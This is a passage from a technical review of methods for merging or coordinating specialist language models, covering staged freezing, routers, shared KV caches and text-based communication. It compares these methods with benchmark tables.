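Freezing everything except the MLPs works less well when fine-tuning has to teach new behaviour. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-use expert this way. It scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training. Tool use relies on special tokens, which the expert couldn't learn with frozen embeddings. When the embeddings and output matrix were also trained, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning on math made no progress until the attention layers were trained too.

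The BAR method unfreezes the model in stages. Only the MLPs change during continued pretraining on domain text. The embeddings and output matrix can also change during supervised fine-tuning, and all the shared weights can change during reinforcement learning. BAR then averages the shared weights that have diverged between the models and trains a router on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety | Overall |
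|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert in its own domain | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 | – |
| BAR | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 |
| Independent models joined by a router | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 46.7 |
| Independent models, weights averaged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| One model retrained on everything | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 50.5 |

BAR's combined model performed almost exactly as well as each expert in its own domain. In the two rows for independent models, the specialists were trained with nothing frozen, and their training included continued pretraining. Averaging all their weights produced a nearly useless model, while a model that kept the MLPs separate and routed between them scored 46.7. A failed weight merge is therefore poor evidence that mixing the MLP outputs of similar specialists would also fail.

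Morrison and colleagues attribute BAR's lead over the routed independent models to its shared frozen expert, which limits how far the specialists diverge. That would explain the large difference in code, but they don't report how well the independent code model performed on its own, so some of the loss may have occurred before mixing. The independent models were better at math and tool use, so limiting divergence may also have limited what the specialists learned.

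BAR makes it easy to upgrade one skill. Using a better code expert raised the combined model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category moved by more than two points. However, the full model runs all five experts for every token. It scored 48.2 with four experts active, but 36.8 with three.

Freezing can also help for reasons unrelated to coordinates. Kumaresan, whose router mixes only final token scores, froze the first four of 24 layers while training the specialists. After 20,000 steps, joining the specialists reportedly improved loss by 17.0% with freezing and 14.7% without. No layer in that design receives another specialist's hidden states, so freezing more likely helped by limiting overfitting or forgetting.

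### Specialists that read a common cache

Cache reuse allows a stricter arrangement, in which one frozen model writes the cache and every specialist learns to read it. *ICaRus* (Woo, Kil and colleagues, 2026) processes each token of the answer twice. The base model computes the token's keys and values, and the specialist, a version of the same model fine-tuned with LoRA, reads the base model's cache and predicts the next token. All the specialists can then share one cache, including the entries for each other's answers. This doubles the computation for each generated token, but the two passes use mostly the same weights and run in parallel, so the delay is small.

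*PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the double computation. Its specialist starts from the base model's cache of the prompt and adds its own keys and values as it answers. Before another specialist takes over, the base model processes the new text and extends the common cache. During training, the specialist learns to predict the next token from the base model's cache, which stays fixed. Specialists without this training lost accuracy as they used more of the base model's cache, and their accuracy collapsed when they used nearly all of it.

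The next table compares both methods with specialists that fill their own caches. ICaRus uses LoRA and PrefillShare uses full fine-tuning, so each has its own comparison. GSM8K tests math and HumanEval tests code.

| Base model and test | Base | LoRA | ICaRus | Full fine-tuning | PrefillShare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 25.9 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 36.6 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
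| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K | 11.8 | 85.4 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HumanEval | 68.3 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 83.5 | 86.6 |

Using a frozen cache therefore reduced accuracy by almost nothing. The base model's keys and values held the information these tasks need, and the specialists learned to use it in the form the base model encodes it. A harder test would use prompts that have no meaning until fine-tuning gives them one, such as the made-up format codes in Zhou's experiment. The frozen model can't encode that meaning in the cache, so the specialist would have to work it out while answering.

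*Activated LoRA* (2025) takes a simpler approach, turning an adapter on only after the text that the base model has already processed. The keys and values for that text match the base model's exactly, so the adapter can reuse them. The paper estimates that computing the adapter's first token then takes roughly T_cache × T_new operations, where T_cache is the number of cached tokens and T_new is the number of new ones. An ordinary adapter needs about (T_cache + T_new)², which is about 80 times as many operations with 8,000 cached tokens and 100 new ones.

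*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that reuse works in both directions, because the base model can also use the cache created for an adapter's input. But the adapter's weights are active while it writes its output, so any other model has to process that text again.

Another approach is to train only the queries and leave the keys and values unchanged. *ATTUNER* (2026) adds a low-rank update to the query matrix in every layer and applies it only to tokens outside the cache. It trains this update on answers that the original model gave with the full context. The stored cache stays valid because the update changes only how later tokens attend to it.

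Ordinary LoRA adapters can also reuse a base model's cache, but the time saved depends on how many specialists share it. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) measured 30 milliseconds to the first token with an 8,000-token cache already built, compared with 486 without one. Building the cache took another 417 milliseconds, so reuse saves very little time for one specialist, while four need about 540 milliseconds of work in total instead of 1,940. The specialists also wrote longer answers to math problems when they reused the cache, so they didn't always finish sooner.

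### Using the same layer at several depths

Distant layers can be more alike than they are in ordinary models. ALBERT, a 2019 variant of BERT, uses the same layer weights at every depth, and the Universal Transformer of 2018 also applies one layer repeatedly. Training must then produce a representation in which the same MLP's outputs are useful both early and late in the network. In ordinary models, each layer can adapt to a single position.

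These designs show that a transformer layer can work at many depths, but they don't show that layers from two specialist models could be combined across depths. ALBERT also normalises the hidden state after each step, so the state's length can't build up with depth as it does in most current models. Pari and colleagues mention earlier work that made the layers within one model more compatible so that a single classifier could use the outputs of several layers, but they knew of no clear way to keep layers compatible across models as the models specialise.

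### Exchanging text instead

Models that exchange text don't need to share internal coordinates. They can differ in width, depth, tokenizer and training, and a new model needs no adapters. People can also read the messages.

Text can carry much less information per token than a hidden state. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision takes up 65,536 bits. Most of those bits are probably useless to the receiving model, but text leaves out some information that a hidden state may contain, such as how likely the alternatives to the chosen word were. Text is also slower, because the sending model must generate it one token at a time and the receiving model must then process it.

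Shi and colleagues partly tested Pari and colleagues' proposal that a router should choose models by reading descriptions of them. In the four-expert comparison, they had a language model read each query and send it to one specialist. This scored 40.0 or 40.8 on average, depending on which language model was the router, compared with 46.7 for mixing MLP outputs inside FlexOlmo. On math, the two routers scored 21.5 and 41.5, so picking the wrong specialist was much of the problem. The specialists also couldn't send each other messages, which the proposal would allow.

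In direct comparisons, hidden states outperform written messages only under narrow conditions. Ramesh and Li's method did better than a written debate. But Deng and colleagues' 2026 transfers of hidden states worked only between copies of one model and failed between model families, where text would still have worked.

Specialists that share a cache can keep the advantages of communicating in text with less computation. In PrefillShare, one specialist's answer becomes part of the next one's prompt, but the base model processes it once for all of them. With four specialists taking turns on the same eight GPUs, the system produced up to 3.9 times as much text per second as one in which each specialist processed everything itself. The slowest 5% of requests also finished up to 4.5 times sooner. Sharing the cache removes much of the repeated processing, but each specialist still has to generate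 its message one token at a time.
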